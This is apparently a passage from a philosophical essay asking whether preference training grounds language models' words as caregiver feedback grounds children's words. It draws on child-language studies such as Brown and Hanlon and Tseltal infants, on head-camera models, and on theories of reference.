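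Each conversation lasted 25 turns. Gemini received a description of one of about 200 play scenes, such as a morning with a bin of fabric squares, water beads and plastic spoons, and instructions to speak like an average parent. After every turn, it also scored the child model's last utterance from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand. For the scoring, the prompt told Gemini to act as a teacher watching the conversation, because Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid inflated scores. An utterance could score well without being grammatical, but repetition lowered the score. The score served as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the kind used in RLHF. During training, the child's age in Gemini's instructions rose from 12 to 36 months.

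The child model became easier to understand, though slowly and unevenly. Its scores rose by about three points per thousand rounds of training, and this trend accounted for only a tenth of the variation in them. Its utterances also became more like those of real children of 20 months, both in conversation with Gemini and in response to things real parents had said. Grammar and word meaning were another matter:

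| Test | After pre-training | After interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the model's word groupings and parts of speech (correlation) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correct endings and compounds for invented words, such as "wugs" | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Match between its word groupings and categories such as animals and food (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Picking the odd word out of three (chance is 33%) | 51% | 52% |

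None of these changes is a consistent improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that interaction may matter more for using language effectively than for building its structure. A different reward might have worked better, as it did when Liu and colleagues rewarded the reuse of sentence patterns.

The tu quoque reply gets some support from Xu and colleagues' finding that a conversation partner's score can push a learner towards being understood, even when nobody corrects it or supplies the right word. They also infer that children learn by this mechanism, but the evidence for that is thin, because a model can come to sound like a child without learning as a child does. They measured the gain in clarity with the same Gemini scores they had used as the reward, so some of the gain may be specific to how Gemini rates clarity. GPT-4's ratings of 125 of the utterances correlated with Gemini's at 0.57,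 which is respectable but low enough that much of the variation in Gemini's scores could be particular to Gemini. Xu and colleagues propose checking the scores against human judgments.

The study doesn't test step 3. The scores measured whether an utterance was easy to understand, and "I want the red spoon" is just as easy to understand when all the spoons are blue. The scene existed only as a description in the instructions to Gemini. Even the two tests of word meaning compare words with other words. An objector would accept that a model could group "dog" with the other animals because the words turn up in similar sentences. Xu and colleagues also note that a real child usually wants to be understood in order to get something else, such as a drink of water. Their model had no such further goal.

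### If speakers settle what is correct

A bolder defence of models rejects the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that approval and truth are separate. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa apply Robert Brandom's philosophy, in which a sentence gets its meaning from its place in reasoning. Part of understanding "this is an apple" is accepting that it implies "this is a fruit". Speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to claim, and they hold one another to it. Arai and Tsugawa read Brandom as holding that whether a claim is true depends on these attitudes among speakers, which they call a consensus theory of truth.

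They then apply the theory to chatbots. On their account, a low rating works as a sanction, much like a listener's objection, and what a model ought to say depends on the preferences people express and the reward model trained on those preferences. They extend this to models that rate each other's answers with no human present.

On this view, the objection that a model is tied to approval and not to truth fails, because it depends on a difference between the two. If speakers' agreement settles what is true, there is no general difference between approval and truth. Children and models would also be in the same position, as the strong reading requires, since other speakers would determine what counts as correct in both cases.

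This defence has serious problems. If all the raters agreed that the Battle of Crécy took place in 1356, and no wider community of speakers disagreed, nothing would make them wrong. The defence also gives up what Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to establish. Arai and Tsugawa describe models as effectively disconnected from worldly facts, and think they are best understood as systems that make no statements about the structure of the world. The tu quoque reply needs children's words to be about the world. A theory on which neither children's words nor models' words have to be about the world therefore removes step 3 as well as the objection.

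Critics have long complained that Brandom's philosophy "loses the world" in this way. He replies by distinguishing what speakers treat as correct from what is correct and, in his later work, by arguing that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us. Either answer would allow for a whole community being wrong about Crécy. But either would also restore the difference between approval and truth, and the objector could then ask again which of the two preference training rewards.

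Arai and Tsugawa are wary of the second answer and leave open whether it can fit their account of models. Yet they also warn that people can distort the truths that reach a model, and this warning seems to depend on some such difference. Their example is a model that believes apples are rainbow-coloured because somebody changed every sentence about red apples in its training data. It is hard to call that a distortion unless apples have a colour that doesn't depend on what the model and its trainers agree to say.

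## The rejoinder that the two kinds of feedback differ where it counts

Critics of the tu quoque reply usually accept that a child's words are about the world and that the child learned them partly through approval. But they argue that the comparison leaves out something the child has and a model lacks. Some think this is the conversation between child and caregiver, and others think it is the child's own experience of things like cows and hot stoves.

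### Learning in company

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey. Somebody who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind, and a system that has been trained only on the words cannot work out what the speaker is using them to convey.

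Their illustration is an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. Once it has learned to predict one castaway's replies well, it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never seen a coconut, but "Cool idea, great job!" was a common reply to similar messages, so it sends that. She may well be satisfied, and as a rater she might have given the reply a good mark. Then a bear chases her, she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to such questions. They think a clever enough octopus would too, so whether its answers are useful in an emergency can't tell us whether its words mean anything.

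Bender and Koller also deny that children learn a language just by hearing it. They cite Dutch children who chose to watch German television and still didn't learn German. In another study they cite, infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after hearing Mandarin on television or radio. They conclude that children need joint attention, which helps them guess what the other person means.

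The linguist Eve Clark gives feedback a larger role. In *Pragmatics in acquisition*, Clark (2014) holds that adults offer children extensive feedback on the form, meaning and use of words, and that these exchanges depend critically on joint attention and on adult and child sharing a place and a conversation. In *Conversation et reformulation dans l'acquisition du langage*, Clark describes two ways in which adults correct an error in their next turn. They can interrupt the conversation briefly to correct it, or use the right form in a reply that continues the topic. Adults also explain how a new word relates to familiar ones, for instance that one thing is a kind or part of another. In *Acquisition in the Course of Conversation*, Clark (1999) says that children aged two and younger use this information and will replace the word they began with. The girl at the fence does this when she switches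 from "horse" to "cow".

The studies of toddlers are good evidence about how children learn words, but weaker evidence about what makes words be about things. Bender and Koller mention toddlers who didn't pick up a new word from a speaker behind a screen. Those toddlers learned no word at all, rather than learning an ungrounded one. Models pick up words easily without joint attention, and the toddler studies can't show whether those words are about anything. Bender and Koller rely on their definition of meaning to settle that.

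Their argument also doesn't cover preference training, because it applies only to systems that do nothing but predict text. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from richer data, such as conversations with notes on whether the speakers succeeded in communicating. A preference rating could count as a very brief note of that kind. A critic who uses their argument against the tu quoque reply must therefore add that ratings leave out whatever joint attention supplies.

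### A borrowed link to the world

Cojocariu (May 2026) argues that the difference lies in the learner's history. If a frog's faulty detector makes it snap at pellets, that same frog goes hungry, because it has to catch flies to eat. Preference training involves two separate systems: the rater deals with the world, and the training changes the model. The model's history of selection, he writes, "borrows its world-connection from the raters".

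By the time a child learns the word "cat", she has watched cats, chased them and perhaps been scratched, and she connects the word to what she learned from those encounters. Cojocariu thinks learning has to happen in this order, so later training on text can't make up for missing encounters. He doesn't think a camera would help either. In his view, the encounters must come one after another, from the learner's own place in the world, and must matter to the learner, whereas developers train models on huge batches of data in parallel.

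Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. "Outside" soon means a lethal vacuum to them, and weaker gravity changes what they call heavy. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu says it would begin to change only when the settlers' own writing entered a later training corpus. This overlooks preference training. A settler rating that advice would mark it down because there is no air outside. Ratings can therefore give a model new information about the world, although Cojocariu could fairly reply that the information is still second-hand.

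Coelho Mollo and Millière think a second-hand connection to the world is enough for grounding. They agree that a model is connected to uranium through people, but they think this explains how its states came to be about uranium and gives no reason to doubt that they are. On their view, a model is one more link in a chain of testimony, like somebody who has learned about democracy from what others say.

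The comparison with a person who has only heard about uranium has a weak point, because that person can usually understand the description through words such as "metal" and "heavy" that she learned partly from handling things. Harnad's example of a zebra, described as a horse with stripes, works in the same way. A model trained only on text has no words learned from direct experience. The uranium example shows that people can learn some words from descriptions alone, but it leaves open whether a learner could learn all of them that way.

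### What makes a difference decisive

Defenders of the tu quoque reply can accept all these contrasts and say that they prove nothing, because any two learners differ somehow. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, remark that children and language models differ in how they learn in too many ways to discuss in detail, and pick out two that bear on their experiment. Two sisters also learn to talk differently, since the younger has an older child to listen to and probably gets less of her parents' time, but nobody concludes that the younger sister's words are meaningless.

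This is a fair answer to a list of differences, however long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that some differences are irrelevant to an argument from analogy and shouldn't weaken it. But one relevant difference can be enough to defeat the argument. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. The philosopher Mary Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

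Paul Bartha, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, proposes a way to find the differences that matter. We first explain what connects the known features to the conclusion in the familiar case, then check whether the new case lacks anything that connection requires. The strong reading of the tu quoque reply holds that models' words are grounded in the same way as children's. To apply Bartha's method to it, we first have to explain what makes the girl's word "cow" about cows. Defenders and critics of the reply both need that explanation.

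A decisive difference between caregiver feedback and preference ratings would have to pass three tests:

- **It is real.** The evidence shows that caregiver feedback has the feature and preference ratings lack it.
- **It is relevant.** Some account of grounding gives a reason why the feature matters.
- **It is uncontradicted.** No child lacks the feature and still means what she says, and no model has it and still fails to.

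For example, the father responds by voice and the rater by clicking. This difference is real, but no serious account of grounding gives the voice a special role, and deaf children who learn to sign from their parents would be a counterexample to any account that did.

The test of contradiction is much easier to apply to children than to models, because nearly everyone agrees that children's words are about things, whereas whether a model fails is the point in dispute. Cojocariu raises a further difficulty, arguing that no assessment in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of words.

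The half of the test that concerns models is also strict, because a feature might be necessary for grounding without being sufficient. A critic may say that a model with the feature still fails because it lacks something else. But the critic then has to name what is missing, or no model could ever count as evidence against the critic's view.

### Two swaps

The father at the fence gives quicker and fuller feedback than the rater, and he may also know more about the subject. Two imaginary cases help separate the form of the feedback from what the evaluator knows.

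Suppose the girl's father sees everything she sees, but nobody, including him, reacts to what she says at the time. On Sundays he reminds her of two remarks from the past week and tells her only which was better. If she called a cow a horse on Tuesday and called a cow a cow on Thursday, he chooses Thursday's remark. She still meets animals and overhears other people talking about them.

She would probably learn slowly, and the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests one reason. Rewarding utterances likely to draw a reply on the same topic lowered the estimated chance of a grammatical sentence by about six to nine percentage points. They suggest this may be because parents stay on topic when they correct a child. A recast such as "yes, he went" corrects the error, but a single number for staying on topic leaves out the correction and rewards the error.

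But slow learning would not change what the girl's word is about. If she ends up calling cows "cows", and objects when a visitor calls one a horse, it would be strange to say that she is talking about her father's Sunday verdicts rather than cows. Unless something else in the story is impossible, she is a counterexample to the claim that a child's words need quick or detailed feedback to be grounded.

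Suppose a model has a rater who answers everything it writes at once and at length. She thanks it, asks what it means, rewrites its clumsy sentences and suggests better words, and the developers train the model on all of this. But she knows no history and can't look anything up. When the model dates the Battle of Crécy to 1356, she praises the clear answer and tidies the grammar, just as she would have done for the correct date, 1346. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, her replies can't give any of the model's states the function of tracking the battle's date, because the actual date had no influence on which states training kept.

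| Form of the feedback | The evaluator knows the facts | The evaluator doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and detailed | The father at the fence | The talkative rater |
| Late, and only better or worse | The father on Sundays, or a rater who looks up the date | A rater who goes by style |

A careful rater gives the model much the same kind of feedback as the Sunday father gives his daughter. If his late, brief verdicts don't disconnect her words from cows, then the fact that the rater's verdicts are late and brief is no reason to think they disconnect the model's words from Crécy. The talkative rater shows that fast, detailed replies don't connect a model to a fact if they would have been the same whatever the fact was.

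Someone who shares Clark's view could object that the girl in the Sunday case might never learn to talk, because nobody answers her and learning depends on exchanges in which adult and child attend to the same thing. No one could ethically test this. But the case requires only that she learn one word, and she can overhear people talking and see cows.

The person who replies also needn't have the knowledge used to evaluate the reply. In a game devised by Stöpler and colleagues, one model summarizes a passage for a second model, which answers a question from the summary alone. The first model's reward depends on how closely that answer matches a known correct one. Because the researchers supplied the correct answers, the reward depends on what the passage contains, even though the second model had no other information about the passage. Similarly, if the developers checked the talkative rater's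 conclusions against a history book, the date of Crécy would affect training after all. However, Stöpler and colleagues were studying grammar, which did not improve, and their game involved only text.

Neither swap changes the learner's own access to the world. The girl can see the cow in both versions of her story, while the model has only text in both of its versions. Cojocariu would say that this difference in access is why her words are grounded and the model's aren't, and that it makes no difference how much the father or the rater knows.

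One more change to the story supports him about the girl. Suppose the Sunday father is blindfolded all week and chooses whichever remark sounds nicer. She may still learn "cow" by listening to other people and looking where they look, and the word would still be about cows. The father's knowledge would then be no more necessary than his speed. But in that case Cojocariu's complaint is about what a model can learn from besides approval, since the girl and the model no longer differ in the kind of feedback they get.

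## The view that feedback does little of the grounding in either case

Most children may learn their first words from other people's talk, with praise and correction adding little. A model's words may also be about the world before any rater reads them, because of the text the model learned from. If so, both sides of the dispute have overrated feedback's role in grounding.

The claim about children would weaken the strong reading of the tu quoque reply, which relies on approval being what children and models have in common. If approval doesn't ground children's words, the comparison gives no reason to think it grounds a model's. The weak reading would still hold, but it would show only that approval does no harm to a word grounded in some other way, and a model might have no other source of grounding.

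The claim about models, if true, would make the approval-versus-truth objection largely irrelevant to grounding. If pre-training has already made the word "Crécy" refer to a place in France, it hardly matters for grounding that raters later reward whatever sounds right, unless preference training can undo that connection.

Feedback could do little to ground children's words without the same being true of models, and vice versa. Someone who doubts that models' words are grounded would gladly accept only the claim about children. Children would then get their grounding from living among the things they talk about, and defenders of models would have to find a substitute for that.

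### Learning from other people's conversations

The psychologist Nameera Akhtar and others have tested whether children can learn a word that nobody says to them. Adults use a new word with each other near the child, and the experimenters later check whether the child has learned it. According to a summary in *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output*, children of two and a half can learn both object names and verbs this way, while children of about two learned only the object names. Two-year-olds can learn names even when they are busy with something else and the speaker doesn't make the word stand out. One experiment found some ability to learn from overheard speech at 16 months.

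Children do not always learn the words they overhear. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* describes research in which American 18-month-olds learned an overheard name only when both speakers were attending to the object. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, add that most experiments on overhearing made the task easy. The child usually had to learn a single word, which the adults repeated and stressed, often while looking or pointing at the object, and there was little else in the room to watch.

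For some words, overhearing may work better than being spoken to. *Beyond adult speech* mentions the idea that later-born children learn pronouns faster because they overhear their parents talking to older siblings. A child whom everyone calls "you" might think "you" is her name. Hearing her mother call her brother "you" would show her the mistake without anyone correcting her.

### Communities where adults say little to infants

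Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, analysed day-long recordings of ten children under three in a farming community in southern Mexico, where mothers carry young infants on their backs for most of the day. They found that people seldom spoke to the children directly, and no more often to the older ones than to the younger. Schick and Stoll (2025), in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, found much the same among the Shipibo-Konibo of the Peruvian Amazon, and compared their figures with earlier ones:

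| Community | Speech to the child (minutes per hour) | Speech to others nearby (minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Tseltal, Mexico | 3.6 | 21 |
| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea | 3.1 | 35.9 |

Tseltal children hear about a third as much speech directed to them as the North American estimate, according to *Early language experience in a Papuan community*. Even so, Casillas and colleagues saw no sign that the Tseltal children were late to babble, say their first words or start combining words. These measures, which the researchers call coarse, don't show how many words the children knew.

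Schick and Stoll warn that such figures depend heavily on method, as research on the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia illustrates. Cristia (2019) reports from direct observation that people talked to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. Casillas and colleagues cite estimates of up to about 4.8 minutes from day-long recordings. When Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, included background and overlapping sounds, their estimate of everything the children heard quadrupled.

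These figures measure speech to children, only some of which is caregiver feedback. Foushee and Srinivasan report that Tseltal adults speak to infants mostly to manage them, with phrases such as "don't cry" or "go to sleep". "Don't cry" is a response to the child, but it gives her no information about her use of words. Useful spoken feedback must therefore take up much less than 3.6 minutes an hour. But exchanges with young Tseltal children are often wordless, and audio recordings don't capture a smile or an object handed over, so they can't show how much feedback these children get in other forms.

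Foushee and Srinivasan tested what such infants know. They sat 21 Tseltal infants, about 11 months old on average, in front of two screens showing different pictures. Each infant's mother kept her eyes closed and named one of the pictures by repeating a sentence she heard through headphones. On average, the share of time an infant spent looking at a picture was about 12 percentage points higher when the mother named it than when she named the other one. The difference was in this direction for all eight pairs of common nouns.

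A further experiment used four titles with which Tseltal adults greet one another, chosen according to the other person's sex and age. Nobody greets an infant with these titles, so infants can learn them only by overhearing. When shown pictures of faces, infants tended to look more at the face that fitted the title. The evidence is weaker than for nouns. The average difference was about the same size, but it fell short of statistical significance when Foushee and Srinivasan compared scores across infants. An analysis that used more of the trials gave a clear result, but it counted looking time in slices of a fiftieth of a second, which can make a small study look more certain than it is. If the result holds up, these infants had connected a word to a kind of person before they could say it, and so before anyone could have praised or corrected them for using it.

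Other evidence from similar communities suggests that speech to children matters more than speech they overhear. Casillas and colleagues cite a study of Yucatec Mayan children in which the variety of words people said to them at 24 months predicted their vocabulary at 35 months. According to Foushee and Srinivasan, no study has found that how much speech children could overhear predicts their later vocabulary. Schick and Stoll found that both kinds of speech predicted which words the Shipibo-Konibo children used most, but speech to the child was the better predictor at every age. They compared words from the same hour of recording, so part of the match may come from people talking about the same things. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*, Casillas herself warned against concluding that speech to children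 doesn't matter.

### A model that watched one child's life

Every child grows up with some response from other people, but a model can be trained without any, so researchers can use one to test how much a learner could get from sights and speech alone. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on footage from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours they used covered about one percent of the child's waking life and yielded 600,000 video frames, paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

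The model turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less alike if they don't. The error signal therefore comes from the recording, and nobody judges the model's answers or labels which word goes with which object.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With 22 common concepts, such as "car", "crib" and "stairs", and pictures from the child's own footage, the model chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time. A version trained on the same frames and utterances in shuffled pairs scored 26.7 percent, so the original model had learned from what the child saw while people were talking. The original model scored only 34.7 percent on a second test, which used 64 kinds of object photographed on a white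 background. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent on the first test and 99.4 percent on the second.

In the footage, people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the model mistakenly came to associate the word with sand. A parent whose child made this mistake could correct it in a few words.

Later studies have extended the result. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) trained separate models on footage from each of three children, about 500 hours in all, and tested them on 41 concepts. The best models for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. Vong and Lake suspect that the third child's models did worst because this child's parents were often discussing something out of view. The original model went through its data up to 400 times, which no child can do, but *Continual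 Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that useful links between words and objects also emerge under more realistic training.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, used 2,441 hours of footage from 48 children. The best model scored 81.6 percent on 60 common objects, but its visual system had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose visual systems had learned only from the children's footage were far less accurate, though still clearly better than chance.

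Frank and colleagues also found that most of the useful information came from a small share of what people said. An automatic rater judged that only about a tenth of the utterances referred to something in view, and a model trained on these alone scored 88.8 percent, higher than with the full set. At the age of one, children have had more hours of experience than the models but recognise few of the tested words. They then improve much faster than the models do. Frank and colleagues speculate that the reasons may include better memory, attention and social understanding.

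These models learned without feedback on anything they did, but their training data probably contained plenty of feedback that parents gave their children. When the girl's father says "That's a cow. Big cow!", he is correcting her. A model trained on the recording would receive the same words only as an utterance paired with a picture of a cow. Much of what a correction teaches may therefore be available to a learner who isn't being corrected. Vong and colleagues also acknowledge that the child's own actions, attention and dealings with other people helped the model by determining what the camera recorded.

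Whether such a model's words are grounded depends on the theory. The model partly fits Harnad's account, since it connects words to an ability to tell things apart by sight. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP has grounded states in their sense, because its training rewards matching pictures with captions and sets no further standard of success in the world. The same doubt applies to Vong and colleagues' model, which learned by the same kind of matching. On that theory, the experiment shows that a learner can learn which word goes with which object without being corrected, but not that this is enough to make the word about the object.

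### Words with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) gives the simplest defence of the corresponding claim about models. It describes ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Peano was a real mathematician, but the tracks aren't about him or anything else. In a second case, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. He read it in a one-sentence article, and it is all he has ever heard about Peano. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the result. But Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

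Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and nobody has praised or corrected his use of the name "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Putnam made a similar point about trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because other speakers, including experts, use it for them.

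By the same reasoning, the girl at the fence was already using a word for horses when she called the cow a horse. Her father corrected a false statement and taught her a new word, but he didn't have to connect "horse" to horses, since English speakers had done that long before.

Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be true of models too. A model learns from strings of text, but people used those strings to talk about things, and the words have that history whether or not the model can discover it. The crucial question is then whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards thinking it does, because models take part in fairly ordinary conversations, but they say their case is not decisive.

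If they are right, the approval-versus-truth objection fails as a claim about grounding. A salesman who tells every customer what she wants to hear about a car is still talking about the car. If a model learned to give the date its raters like for the Battle of Crécy, its answer would be false but would still refer to the battle, just as Luke's false statement still referred to Peano. But this makes reference easy to achieve, and the objector could give up the point about reference and keep the complaint that preference training rewards convincing falsehoods.

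In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replies that Mandelkern and Linzen leave out part of Kripke's account. Kripke wrote that a person who picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. If someone hears about Napoleon and gives the name to her cat, her name for the cat doesn't refer to the emperor, even though the word has the same history as everyone else's. If a model can't intend to keep a word's reference, the history of its training text isn't enough to make its words refer.

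Ostertag also argues that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. People have always used "water" around H₂O, but wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, so something other than history must explain why "water" doesn't mean oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem, he thinks, because they use "water" differently in different situations. The problem resembles that of saying what the frog's detector is for.

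Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the point about intention. They think a speaker may need only an implicit intention to use words as others do, like that of a small child who can't explain what reference is. They leave open whether a model can have even this, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds. They disagree, then, about what sort of mind, if any, a speaker needs, and raters' votes have no obvious bearing on that question.

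Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, a boy who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows him text and sends replies straight from his brain. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that he refers to Peano. The example is a good reply to Cojocariu, who thinks a learner must encounter things before learning words for them. It is less useful for deciding whether feedback matters, because people may be answering Izzy through the screen all along. He is also human, so it is easy to credit him with the intention that Ostertag requires.

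### What pre-training alone can select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose main argument relies on preference training, also argue that pre-training can sometimes ground a model's states without any ratings. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model would predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising each description. Training to predict text can therefore strengthen internal states because they carry information about the world the text describes.

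Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Li and colleagues didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but they found internal states that matched the position on the board. Nanda and colleagues then identified the patterns of activity that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in these patterns, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board, so it was using the patterns to make its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training gave these states the function of tracking the board, so that a state is wrong if it doesn't match the actual position.

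They admit that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a game has fixed rules and a small set of pieces and positions. Othello is also favourable because the moves so far determine exactly where every disc is, so a model that represents the board wrongly will sooner or later predict an illegal move. But a model can get the date of a battle wrong and still predict text well if it repeats an error that most of its sources share, as in Williams's example of Warsaw.

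Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect pre-training to ground states only in limited domains. The objection about approval would not apply there, because the grounding would not depend on preference training. They would still need the argument from preference training in other domains, where the objection would still apply.

### Whether correction is idle

The Tseltal infants and the models trained on head-camera footage show that a learner can connect some words to things without being corrected. This leaves open whether correction helps when a child does get it.

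Feedback may still contribute something to grounding. Vong and colleagues estimated that one picture with a direct label was worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech, and feedback such as "That's a cow" is close to a direct label. The evidence for learning without correction also comes mostly from names for objects and people. Two-year-olds had trouble with overheard verbs, and Frank and colleagues deliberately left verbs and other kinds of words out of their study.

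Speeding up learning is not the same as grounding, though, and theories of grounding disagree about what correction does. If a word refers because of its history, the father's correction changes what his daughter believes about the animal in the field, but her words would have been about horses and cows without it. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, it matters why a state was kept. If the girl keeps a way of recognising cows partly because she learned from other people's responses when she was right, those responses helped to give it its function. Overhearing people, and finding a cow where somebody said there was one, could have given it the same function.

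Correction may also have a role on Kripke's view, although Kripke didn't give it one. A speaker who intends to use a word as others do should be willing to change when she learns that she has been using it differently. The girl shows this willingness when she switches from "horse" to "cow". A child who had never been corrected could have the same intention, so correction doesn't create it, but correction is one of the few occasions when it shows. Preference training also changes how a model uses words, but the developers make that change, so it is weaker evidence that the model intends anything.

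## What caregivers and raters approve of

An evaluator who knows the facts can still reward something other than truth. The girl's father can see that the animal is a cow and clap just because she tried a new word. The rater may know when the Battle of Crécy took place and still choose the answer with the tidier layout. So it also matters how much evaluators' approval depends on truth in practice.

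### Truth before grammar

In the 1960s Roger Brown, the psychologist who described the "original word game", and his colleagues at Harvard recorded three preschool children talking at home. The children were Eve, a graduate student's daughter; Adam, a Boston minister's son; and Sarah, a clerk's daughter (Brown, Cazden and Bellugi-Klima). The team had at least two hours of conversation a month for each child, mostly with the mother.

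Brown and Camille Hanlon used these transcripts in *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech* (1970) to test Skinner's idea that parents teach children to talk by rewarding them. They listed the exchanges in which a parent responded with approval, such as "That's right" or "Very good", or disapproval, such as "That's wrong" or "No". Then they compared the grammar of the approved and disapproved sentences (procedure quoted in Seedhouse, *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*, 2010). If parents were rewarding grammar, the approved sentences should have been better formed, but Brown and Hanlon found not "even a shred of evidence" that they were. Parents also misunderstood badly formed questions no more often than well-formed ones.

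The parents responded mainly to whether what the child said was true. When Eve said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother answered, "That's right", despite the grammatical errors. Adam said of a television programme, "And Walt Disney comes on Tuesday", which was grammatical, but his mother told him, "No, he does not." Brown and his colleagues noted the irony that children raised this way grow up to speak grammatically but not especially truthfully.

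The study became famous for its finding about grammar. If nobody tells children which sentences are ungrammatical, they must find out some other way, and many linguists took this as evidence that children are born knowing a good deal about grammar. The finding about truth matters more to the dispute about grounding. The two examples are like a pair of answers in which the less accurate one looks better. Both mothers judged by truth, approving Eve's clumsy but true sentence and rejecting Adam's polished but false one.

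This suggests that caregivers' approval is partly a truth signal. Brown and Hanlon's result counts against Skinner's account of how children learn grammar, but it also helps his account of how "red" comes to depend on red things, which they did not intend. That account needs adults who approve of a word when it fits what is there, as Adam's mother seems to have done.

The evidence about truth is less systematic than the evidence about grammar, because Brown and Hanlon compared approval only with grammar and based their claim about truth on reading the exchanges. They also judged truth by what the adult took the child to mean. The adult, they write, "fits" a proposition to the child's "generally incomplete and often deformed sentence". "He a girl" is true only if the listener ignores "he". A mother who interpreted the sentence less generously might have said no to it while caring just as much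 about truth.

### What the critics changed

Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, repeated the study with 40 mothers and their children, ten children at each age from two to five. Again, the mothers' explicit approval and disapproval were unrelated to whether a child's sentence was grammatical. But the mothers of two-year-olds were more likely to repeat an ungrammatical sentence than a grammatical one. Hirsh-Pasek and her colleagues left open whether children can use this cue.

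A repetition can mean several things, however. A caregiver who repeats "baby" with a falling voice is confirming what the child said, while one who repeats it with a rising voice is asking whether she meant it. In *Feedback to first language learners*, Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) distinguished these two uses. They also objected that Brown and Hanlon had looked at too narrow a range of responses, mainly explicit verdicts. They recorded four American mothers at home with their two-year-olds and coded the mothers' responses, including those without a verdict.

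Demetras and colleagues found that explicit approval made up about 15 percent of four mothers' immediate responses, and explicit correction about 3 percent. When they sorted the same responses by their role in the conversation, half continued it and about a quarter were requests for the child to clarify. All four mothers mostly continued the conversation after a well-formed utterance, and three of them mostly asked for clarification after an ill-formed one.

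Much of what these children learned from their mothers' responses, then, was whether they had been understood. When Ben said "hat", his mother asked, "She has a hat on?" She may have been unsure which word he had said, what he meant by it, or what he wanted her to do. Six judges could not reliably tell which kind of problem had prompted such responses, except when it was pronunciation. A child can learn little from such responses about whether she was right, and the scores in Xu and colleagues' simulation have the same limitation.

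Like Brown and Hanlon, Demetras and colleagues found that almost all explicit verdicts concerned the meaning or truth of what the child had said. When Alex said "orange juice", for example, his mother told him that it wasn't orange.

Approvals outnumbered corrections by about five to one, and none of the immediate responses from Ben's mother was a correction. If mothers' approval depends on truth, this may be because two-year-olds mostly talk about what is in front of them and get it right. It may also be because mothers let many mistakes pass. Counting how often mothers approved false statements would help decide between these explanations. A caregiver who approves nearly everything her child says gives the child little information about truth, even if she never rejects a true statement.

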